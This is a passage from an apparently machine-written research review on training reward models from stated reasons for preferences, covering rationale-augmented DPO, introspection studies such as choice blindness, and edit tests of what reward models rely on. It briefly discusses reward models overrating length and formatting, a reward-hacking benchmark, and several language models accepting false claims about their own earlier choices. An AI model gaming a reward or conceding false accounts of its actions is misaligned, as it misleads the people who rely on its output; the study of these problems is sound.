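The second term trains the chatbot to explain why the winning answer won. The main experiments used $\gamma = 2$ and up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. A 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral wrote the rationales and was also the model being trained. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained only to imitate the preferred answers.

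On Orca, ordinary DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60 per cent with 9,000 pairs. DPO with rationales reached that level with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66 per cent. In head-to-head comparisons, models trained on only 1,000 pairs with rationales beat the best ordinary DPO models, which were trained on 11,000 or 12,000 pairs. Rationales also improved another training method, ORPO, with the rationale version winning 55 per cent of comparisons against the ordinary version and losing 43 per cent.

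Part of the advantage may come from the judge. GPT-4o was asked which answer was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", and the rationales often cited conciseness as a strength. On Orca, the model trained with rationales wrote answers less than a fifth as long as the DPO model's. The rationales may have taught the model to suit this particular judge. Length probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since rationales also raised win rates on a benchmark that corrects for length and raised accuracy on trivia questions by 0.8 and 1.6 points.

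A small language model wrote the rationales, so nearly all of the annotators' pay is for labels. *Text2Grad* (2025) puts the price of its machine-written critiques of individual passages at about a tenth of a cent per sample. Using a third as many labels would therefore cut annotators' pay to about a third, but it would not be evidence about rationales written by people.

### What the theorem assumes

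Just and colleagues also offer a theorem about why rationales should reduce the data needed. In it, $Z$ is the preference, $R$ the rationale, $S$ the question with its two answers, and $\theta$ the trained model. The entropy $H(R\mid Z)$ is the average number of bits still needed to specify $R$ once $Z$ is known. The mutual information $I(\theta;Z)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing either $\theta$ or $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the other.

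The generalisation error is the average gap between a model's loss on its $n$ training examples and its loss on new ones. With and without rationales, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_{\text{ra}};Z)+\eta_1+\delta\big)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_{\text{un}};Z)+I(\theta_{\text{un}};S\mid Z)\big)},$$

where $\sigma$ describes how much the loss varies. The term $I(\theta_{\text{un}};S\mid Z)$ is what a model without rationales absorbs from the questions and answers beyond the preferences, including irrelevant detail. The theorem assumes that a model with rationales absorbs at most $\delta$ of this, and that $H(R\mid Z)$ is at most $\eta_1$. In words, the rationale must contain little beyond what goes with the preference.

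Suppose both models store 100 bits of information about the preferences, and the model trained without rationales also stores 200 bits of other detail. For the same bound, the model trained with rationales needs a third as much data as the other if $\eta_1+\delta$ is zero, and just as much if it is 200.

The condition on $\eta_1$ is very demanding, since a rationale that met it perfectly would only restate which answer won. If a rationale names one of 32 reasons, all equally likely whichever answer wins, then $H(R\mid Z)$ is 5 bits. In the earlier counting argument, those 5 bits identified the deciding feature, but here they make the condition harder to meet. The bound covers the whole dataset, so 3,000 such rationales contribute up to 15,000 bits.

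A second result measures how much a rationale reveals about the preference. If the answers alone make one option 73 per cent likely to win, a rationale that always points to the winner provides 0.84 bits of information about it, one that points to the winner 90 per cent of the time provides 0.43 bits, and one that is right half the time provides none. The mathematics gives little support to the measured saving, because the training data already include the winner and because the theorem concerns a model that predicts the preference from the rationale, whereas the experiments train a model to write the rationale from the preference.

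### General, detailed and irrelevant rationales

To test whether extra detail does harm, the researchers generated two kinds of rationale. General ones cited qualities such as clarity or directness, while detailed ones referred to specific parts of the answers. Models trained on general rationales reached a high win rate with fewer pairs than those trained on detailed ones. The researchers suggest that general qualities transfer more easily because they recur across examples.

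The advantage is less clear in their wider results. Averaging over six values of $\gamma$ gives these win rates against DPO on Orca:

| Starting model | General rationales | Detailed rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 56.2 | 50.0 |

Detailed rationales did not help Zephyr, but they worked as well as general ones with the other two models. Detail seems to slow learning in some cases without always worsening the final result.

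Irrelevant rationales did much more harm. When the researchers shuffled the detailed rationales so that each was attached to the wrong pair, the model trained on them won less than 1 per cent of contests against a model trained on the originals. When they reversed the meaning of the general rationales, the win rate was 10 per cent. The loss term rewards the model for reproducing whatever text it receives, so a developer can't assume that a bad rationale will be harmless.

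### Results with reasons that people wrote

Human-written explanations have a weaker record of saving data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had annotators write justifications for their preferences, then trained several kinds of reward model on the same 6,766 pairs, starting from Llama 3.1 70B. One model learned to write the justification before naming the preferred response, and another learned only to name the preferred response.

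| Trained on (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues) | RewardBench | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human justifications, then the winner | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| The winner only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Strength of preference, scalar model | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |

The justifications helped on hard chat questions, which most resemble the training data, and hurt on mathematics and code. They also took extra work to write, so on this benchmark they were less efficient by every measure. The annotators' effort was most useful when they rated, from 1 to 3, how much better the winner was. The scalar model used this rating to weight each pair. The researchers note that the dataset was small and the justifications had no set format. Their model also learned only by imitation, while later methods reward a model for making the same points as people.

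Those later methods have not been consistently better. RM-NLHF scored 0.3 points above training on labels alone with one starting model and 0.2 points below with another when Li and colleagues retrained it alongside their own method. Their method gained 3.3 and 2.9 points, but it also used a large language model, Qwen3.7-Max.

One of their baselines is the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which rewards a model for giving human reasons and can use only pairs with critiques. It averaged 65.9 after training on 12,000 of these pairs, the same as a model trained on 60,000 labels without critiques. It is unclear whether the critiques account for this fivefold difference in labels, because nobody trained a model on the labels of those 12,000 pairs alone. The other 48,000 labels may have added little.

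Scheurer and colleagues come close to comparing the two kinds of feedback by time. By their timings, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 written comments take about 250. They used the comparisons to train a reward model that picked the best of 64 summaries, and the comments to improve the summarising model directly. People preferred the comparison method's summaries, even though its feedback took about a third of the time. However, generating 64 summaries takes more computation. Using both kinds of feedback worked best.

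CH-Wang and colleagues found the opposite result with nearly equal human time. A chatbot trained on rewrites of the disliked passages had an Elo score 169 points higher than one trained on plain comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of contests. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 4 to 247 points. This method does not train a reward model either.

### The savings side by side

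| Study | Who wrote the explanations | Baseline | Unit of cost | Headline saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | People | Human learners | Rounds of a game | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues | People | Learning from the choice alone | Messages | Not measured; 6 points more accurate |
| Peng and colleagues | Simulated users, then 36 people | Comparisons | Pairs shown | Fewer pairs, no overall figure |
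| Holk and colleagues | Simulated users, then 40 people | Comparisons | Queries | 2 times, simulated only |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated users, then 10 people | Comparisons | Queries and time | 11% less time per query |
| Hwang and colleagues (ReCouPLe) | A program that knew the true reward | Comparisons | Comparisons per task | 10 times on one task |
| Wang, Zeng and colleagues (RLBFF) | People | Preferences on the same answers | Answers | Not measured; 3.4 points on RM-Bench |
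| Ye and colleagues | Language models | Plain pairs | Pairs | Up to 40 times |
| Ankner and colleagues | Language models | Same pairs | Pairs | Not measured; about 5 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Language models | Plain pairs | Pairs | 10 times |
| Wang, Wei and colleagues (RationalRewards) | A language model that knew the human choice | Other published models | Pairs | 10 to 20 times |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues (RM-NLHF) | People, for 22% of pairs | Labels on the same pairs | Pairs | Not measured; 1.9 points |
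| Li and colleagues | People, for 20% of pairs | Labels on the same pairs | Pairs | Not measured; about 3 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Game software | Same feedback, simpler search | Turns | Not measured |
| Just and colleagues | A language model | DPO | Pairs | 3 times |
| Scheurer and colleagues | People | Comparisons | Samples | None; comparisons did better |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | People | Labels on the same pairs | Pairs | None; 1.9 points worse |
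| CH-Wang and colleagues | People | Comparisons | Annotators' time | Not measured; 169 Elo points for 9% more time |

Every data saving of threefold or more comes from explanations that a language model or a program wrote. No study with human explanations measured how many plain comparisons the explanations replaced.

### What else could explain the savings

Some of the apparent gain from feedback comes from knowledge already in the pretrained model. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiments, people preferred a language model's revised summary to the original 63.9 per cent of the time when the model used a person's comment, and 59.4 per cent of the time when it revised without one. About two-thirds of the improvement over an even split therefore needed no feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues report no comparison with unaided revisions, so part of their lead may come from the model's own ability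 to revise. The same concern applies to GPT-4 Turbo's critiques in the work of Ye and colleagues, and to the text encoder that links reasons to tasks in ReCouPLe.

If only the explanation arm of a study has a teacher model, the teacher's contribution could easily be mistaken for that of the explanations, so a fair baseline would have the same help. Banerjee and colleagues show how much difference that help could make, although they studied labels without explanations. They estimate that $100 buys 76 human comparisons, or about 9,800 for which a language model writes the conversations and picks the winners. At every shared budget up to $1,000, chatbots trained on the machine-made data did at least as well as those trained on human data. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of three starting models, and never did on summarisation. A language model judged the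 results, which may have favoured the machine-made data.

Counts of feedback also tend to leave out pretraining data. Yang and colleagues' user study collected 200 corrections, but pretraining had already used 496 sentences. If those sentences count as feedback, the study used about three and a half times as much language as the 200 corrections alone. Spread over a thousand users, they would add about half a sentence per user, so pretraining data matters much less for a product than for an experiment.

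Simulated speakers add a different bias, because a program that has access to the true reward, as in ReCouPLe, never mentions a feature that doesn't matter. People have a similar advantage when researchers assign their preferences. The damage from shuffled and reversed rationales suggests that mistaken reasons could quickly cancel out the data savings.

Finally, some tests consist largely of cases in which a spurious feature favours the wrong answer. Suppose a reward model trained on explanations is right 90 per cent of the time everywhere, and one trained on comparisons is right 92 per cent of the time on ordinary pairs but only 60 per cent when colour or length is misleading. The model trained on explanations is better overall only if more than one pair in 16 is misleading. It would lead by 30 points on a test made up entirely of misleading pairs and trail by two on a test of ordinary pairs.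 Misleading cases deserve extra weight because reinforcement learning tends to favour behaviour that a reward model overrates, but how much extra weight is an empirical question that can't be settled with a specially built test set.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most informative experiment would hold paid hours constant. The same annotators, judging by their own standards, would spend half their time on plain comparisons and half on comparisons with written reasons, in random order and on fresh answers. Training, breaks and discarded work would count towards the hours.

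The number of examples in each arm would depend on the task. At the timings for Reddit summaries, 100 hours per arm would yield about 5,850 plain comparisons or 1,480 with comments. For long answers, it would yield about 860 or 790, so explanations would need to save much less data to match plain comparisons.

Both arms would start from the same pretrained model and have access to the same teacher. Two further arms would need almost no more human time. One would replace the human reasons with ones the teacher wrote after seeing the choices, and use the hours saved to collect more comparisons. The other would shuffle the human reasons between pairs, as Just and colleagues did, to check whether the content of the reasons matters.

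The researchers would then test each reward model on ordinary pairs and on misleading ones. They would also use each model to train a chatbot, and have people compare the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Repeating this after 25, 50 and 100 hours of annotation would show how many hours of plain comparisons match a given number of hours with reasons, and whether the saving shrinks as data accumulate, as it did for Ye and colleagues. If the annotators' reasons did no better than the teacher model's, they would have added nothing useful beyond what that model could infer from the annotators' choices.

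## Whether people's stated reasons can be trusted

If someone prefers an answer because it is longer but says the reason is clarity, a reward model trained on that explanation learns the wrong basis for the preference. Methods that learn from stated reasons work only if such mistakes are fairly rare. Since the 1970s, psychologists have had grounds to doubt that they are.

### Misreported influences

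In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a series of small experiments in which they varied something and asked people whether it had affected them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts the best known, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

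In another of the experiments, which is closer to an annotator's work, students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warm or cold. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said that the traits had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike of him had made them find the traits irritating. An annotator who dislikes an answer for some other reason might likewise say that they dislike it because it is unclear.

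People also reported influences that had no effect. Students read an extract from a novel either with or without a passage about a messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who did not read it predicted much the same effect. Both groups probably applied a common theory of what moves readers. Agreement between annotators, which RLBFF uses to filter its criteria, may therefore reflect only a shared theory of what makes an answer good.

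Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper could accurately describe comparing the fabrics without knowing why the right-hand pair seemed better. People may therefore be able to report how they decided, but learning a reward model from their explanations still requires information about what caused their judgements.

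### Reasons for choices people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including those who mentioned it only afterwards, the detection rate was at most 26 per cent. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

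Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, while others could only have described the face originally chosen. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the explanations of swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. So a developer can't identify false reasons by how sure people sound.

Choice blindness has been replicated, but the share of swaps that people notice varies a lot. A computerised version in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that participants noticed 16.9 per cent of swaps immediately. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5 per cent of manipulations. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen. People detected no more than a third of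 the swaps overall, and no more than half even for flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people who were shown the picture they had rejected. Their pupils widened whether or not they reported the swap, which suggests that many had noticed. Johansson had earlier told the British Psychological Society that interviews ruled out the possibility that people were simply afraid to speak up. This disagreement matters much less for reward learning than for theories of the mind, because people who silently notice a swap can still give a false reason.

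### Choice blindness in preference labelling

Wu repeated the experiment with 50 online annotators who compared chatbot answers. In four trials per annotator, the page that asked for a justification showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Annotators reported only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 annotators reported none. The justifications they wrote after unreported swaps were similar in length to those for their real choices and took a similar time to write.

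One annotator picked an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The justification page showed the other answer, which states that Lucifer is itself a planet. The annotator praised this answer for giving "specific and accurate information" and cited its claim about brightness. Other justifications matched the original choice, and some were too vague to match either answer.

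The design made swaps easy to miss, since annotators could no longer see the two answers side by side. Many of the choices may also have been close to arbitrary, because the annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time. The study shows that annotators can justify a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't measure how often their reasons are false in ordinary annotation, where nobody swaps the answers.

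Ordinary annotation practice sometimes comes close to a swap, though. According to *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), the creators of rationale datasets typically give annotators a label to justify, whether or not the annotators would have chosen it.

Language models are not an obvious remedy. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the opposite of their actual answer. Nine almost always rejected this false claim when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only their verdict, four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from accepting 1.5 per cent of the false claims to 51.7 per cent.

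### Evidence that people know what they value

The strongest evidence for trusting stated reasons comes from a study with a design much like reward learning. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or kitchen quality. Afterwards, people rated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices.

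The correlation between each person's stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People judged their own weights more accurately than did observers who saw all their choices and were paid for accuracy, so they weren't just inferring the weights from their own behaviour. They were also more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

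Part of this accuracy came from people who used a single attribute, which is easy to report. They made up about half the sample in the studies of homes. Without them, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. More importantly, the researchers supplied the attributes and people reported on a hundred choices at once, whereas an annotator who explains one preference has to pick a reason from an open-ended set of properties, with much less experience to go on. Developers might get more reliable information by occasionally asking annotators what they have been looking for than by asking for a reason every time.

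### How giving a reason can change the choice

Even an accurate reason could cause trouble if giving it changes the preference. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who just rated the jams. According to a JoVE video lesson on the experiment, the average correlation with the experts was nearly 0.6 without reasons and below 0.2 with them.

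In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. As in the first study, analysing their reasons reduced their agreement with expert opinion. So did rating every attribute of every course, which can make people distinguish less between the options. Methods that ask about every feature, such as Peng and colleagues', could have the same problem.

Experts are a questionable standard for someone's taste in jam, so *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) used people's own later opinions instead. Forty-three students looked at two art posters and three humorous ones. Half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and then all of them chose one to keep.

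| Wilson and colleagues | Wrote no reasons | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 21 | 22 |
| Chose an art poster | 95% | 64% |
| Satisfaction about three weeks later (standardised) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people focus on features that are easy to put into words, adopt the attitude those features imply, and later drift back to their original view. If annotators do the same, their choices will shift towards properties such as headings and length, which are easier to name than good prose. Reward models already tend to overvalue these properties.

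The closest evidence from a labelling task concerns image quality. *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!* reports that explaining a choice seems to draw attention to less important attributes, while people who decide silently put more emphasis on the most important one.

How people are asked for reasons also affects the reasons they give. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared a control group with annotators who were encouraged to draw on their lived experience. The encouragement raised the share of rationales that rested on the annotator's own position from 20.8 to 50.8 per cent, but the share that committed to a single reading changed little, from 64.2 to 70.8 per cent. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) also found that reading a model's rationale can change how plausible people find an answer.

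None of these studies tests whether writing a reason changes which chatbot answer people prefer. This would be easy to test by asking a random half of the annotators for reasons and comparing the two groups' choices. Until someone does, it would be safer to record the choice before asking for the reason. Annotators who know they will have to explain themselves may still choose differently, so it would be even safer to ask for reasons on a random sample of pairs without warning.

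### What a false reason does to a reward model

In the toy-box example, where the large box is always red, a false reason can favour size over colour, which a careless click can't do. If the program again assumes that 90 per cent of people who care about size say "because it is larger", and that 10 per cent of people who care about colour say it too, each such remark multiplies the odds in favour of size by nine. If five people who really care about colour say it, the odds rise to about 59,000 to 1. One choice of a small red box over a large blue one would divide the odds by only 7.4, so reversing them would take six such choices, and the training data contain none.

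Most of this harm comes from overconfidence. If the program assumed 60 and 40 per cent instead, the same five remarks would raise the odds to less than 8 to 1. A developer could estimate these percentages by checking how well people's reasons predict their other choices.

### Fallible labels, checkable claims and second thoughts

A reward model trained without the stated reasons would still depend on labels from the same people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without having a real preference. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the study's data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

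Such errors are hard to see in the usual statistics. Wu trained reward models on data with a known share of labels reversed. Reversing 10 per cent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when 16 per cent were reversed for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. With half reversed, the labels carried no information, and the scores followed answer length more closely than before. Still, some errors in bare labels are easier to cancel than false reasons. In the stocking experiment, shuffling the order of the stockings would cancel the effect of position on the choices but would not remove an invented remark about the knit.

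That remark would be easy to check, however, because the stockings were identical. Many reasons for preferring an answer concern visible properties, such as whether it cites a source or obeys a word limit. A fact-checker could also have caught the praise for the claim that Lucifer is a planet. Such checks remove reasons that are false about the answer, but they can't show that a true remark was the person's real reason. Someone may say they preferred an answer because it cites its sources, and be right that it does, but have chosen it for its length.

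A reason given on reflection may also be a better guide to what a person would endorse than their first reaction. In *Time Is Money*, people encouraged to think carefully about financial choices scored 0.81 on a measure of how well they maximised expected value, compared with 0.71 for people told to rely on intuition. The poster study suggests the opposite, since people who reflected were less happy with their choice afterwards. The results may differ because people can calculate the answer to a financial choice, while much of a picture's appeal is hard to put into words. If so, reasons should help most with accuracy, code and instructions, and least with humour or style. Expertise may also help. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot.

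### Testing what the reward model relies on

Even a true reason is useful only if the reward model learns to use it. A model can rank answers correctly for the wrong reason, just as it can reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. Researchers can test for this by changing only one property of an answer and checking whether the score changes. The ReCouPLe experiments did this by swapping the colours of cubes, but for text, someone first has to guess which property to change.

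*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to make these guesses about an existing reward model that outputs only scores. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers, and is told which one the reward model scored higher. It then names properties that may account for the difference, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." Training has two stages:

1. The explainer learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs.
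2. It writes several explanations for each of another 4,000 pairs. A second language model tests each explanation by editing the answers, and the explainer learns through DPO to prefer explanations that pass.

The test makes two edits. It adds the property $m$ to the lower-scoring answer $y^L$ and removes it from the higher-scoring answer $y^H$. The explanation passes if

$$r(y^L_{+m}) > r(y^L) \quad\text{and}\quad r(y^H_{-m}) < r(y^H).$$

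The researchers evaluated the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. The table shows how often both edits moved the score in the expected direction, using the explainer with 4 billion parameters:

| Explanations that passed both edits (*RewardExplainer*) | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
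| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Explainer after the first stage | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| Explainer after both stages | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the edits clearly helped, and a small model outperformed the larger one it had learned from. But more than half of the small model's explanations still failed. The test is also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of explanations would pass by chance. The success rate of random edits would be a better baseline.

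In one published example, the proposed property is that the answer invites the user to say which kind of wave they mean. An edit added this invitation to the weaker answer, and the answer's score rose from −4.16 to −1.69. But the edit also deleted an odd question about water waves on the moon, which may explain much of the rise. Removing the invitation from the better answer lowered its score only from 4.63 to 4.31.

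The researchers then used the explainer to repair the reward models. They looked for properties that passed both edit tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral, these included padding, polished wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They added the properties to rejected answers, kept the pairs in which the preferred answer was still better, and trained the reward model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. They trained a control model on the same number of pairs, all ordinary.

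| Accuracy on RewardHackBench (*RewardExplainer*) | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.2 | 76.9 | 70.2 |
| More ordinary data | 74.8 | 77.6 | 76.2 |
| Targeted pairs and ordinary data | 77.8 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

The targeted pairs helped all three models, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain. Accuracy on JudgeBench changed by less than two points from the original models.

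These reward models were trained on preferences without reasons. The same edits would work on a model trained on reasons, and the annotators' reasons would already identify the properties to test. If annotators said they preferred an answer because it cited sources, removing the citations should lower its score. If it doesn't, the model has not learned from that reason, even if it predicts the annotators' choices well.

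Developers could also show annotators the same edited answers. Someone who claims to have chosen an answer for its citations should like it less without them. If they still prefer it just as strongly, the stated reason probably did not decide their choice, and developers can give that reason less weight before training.
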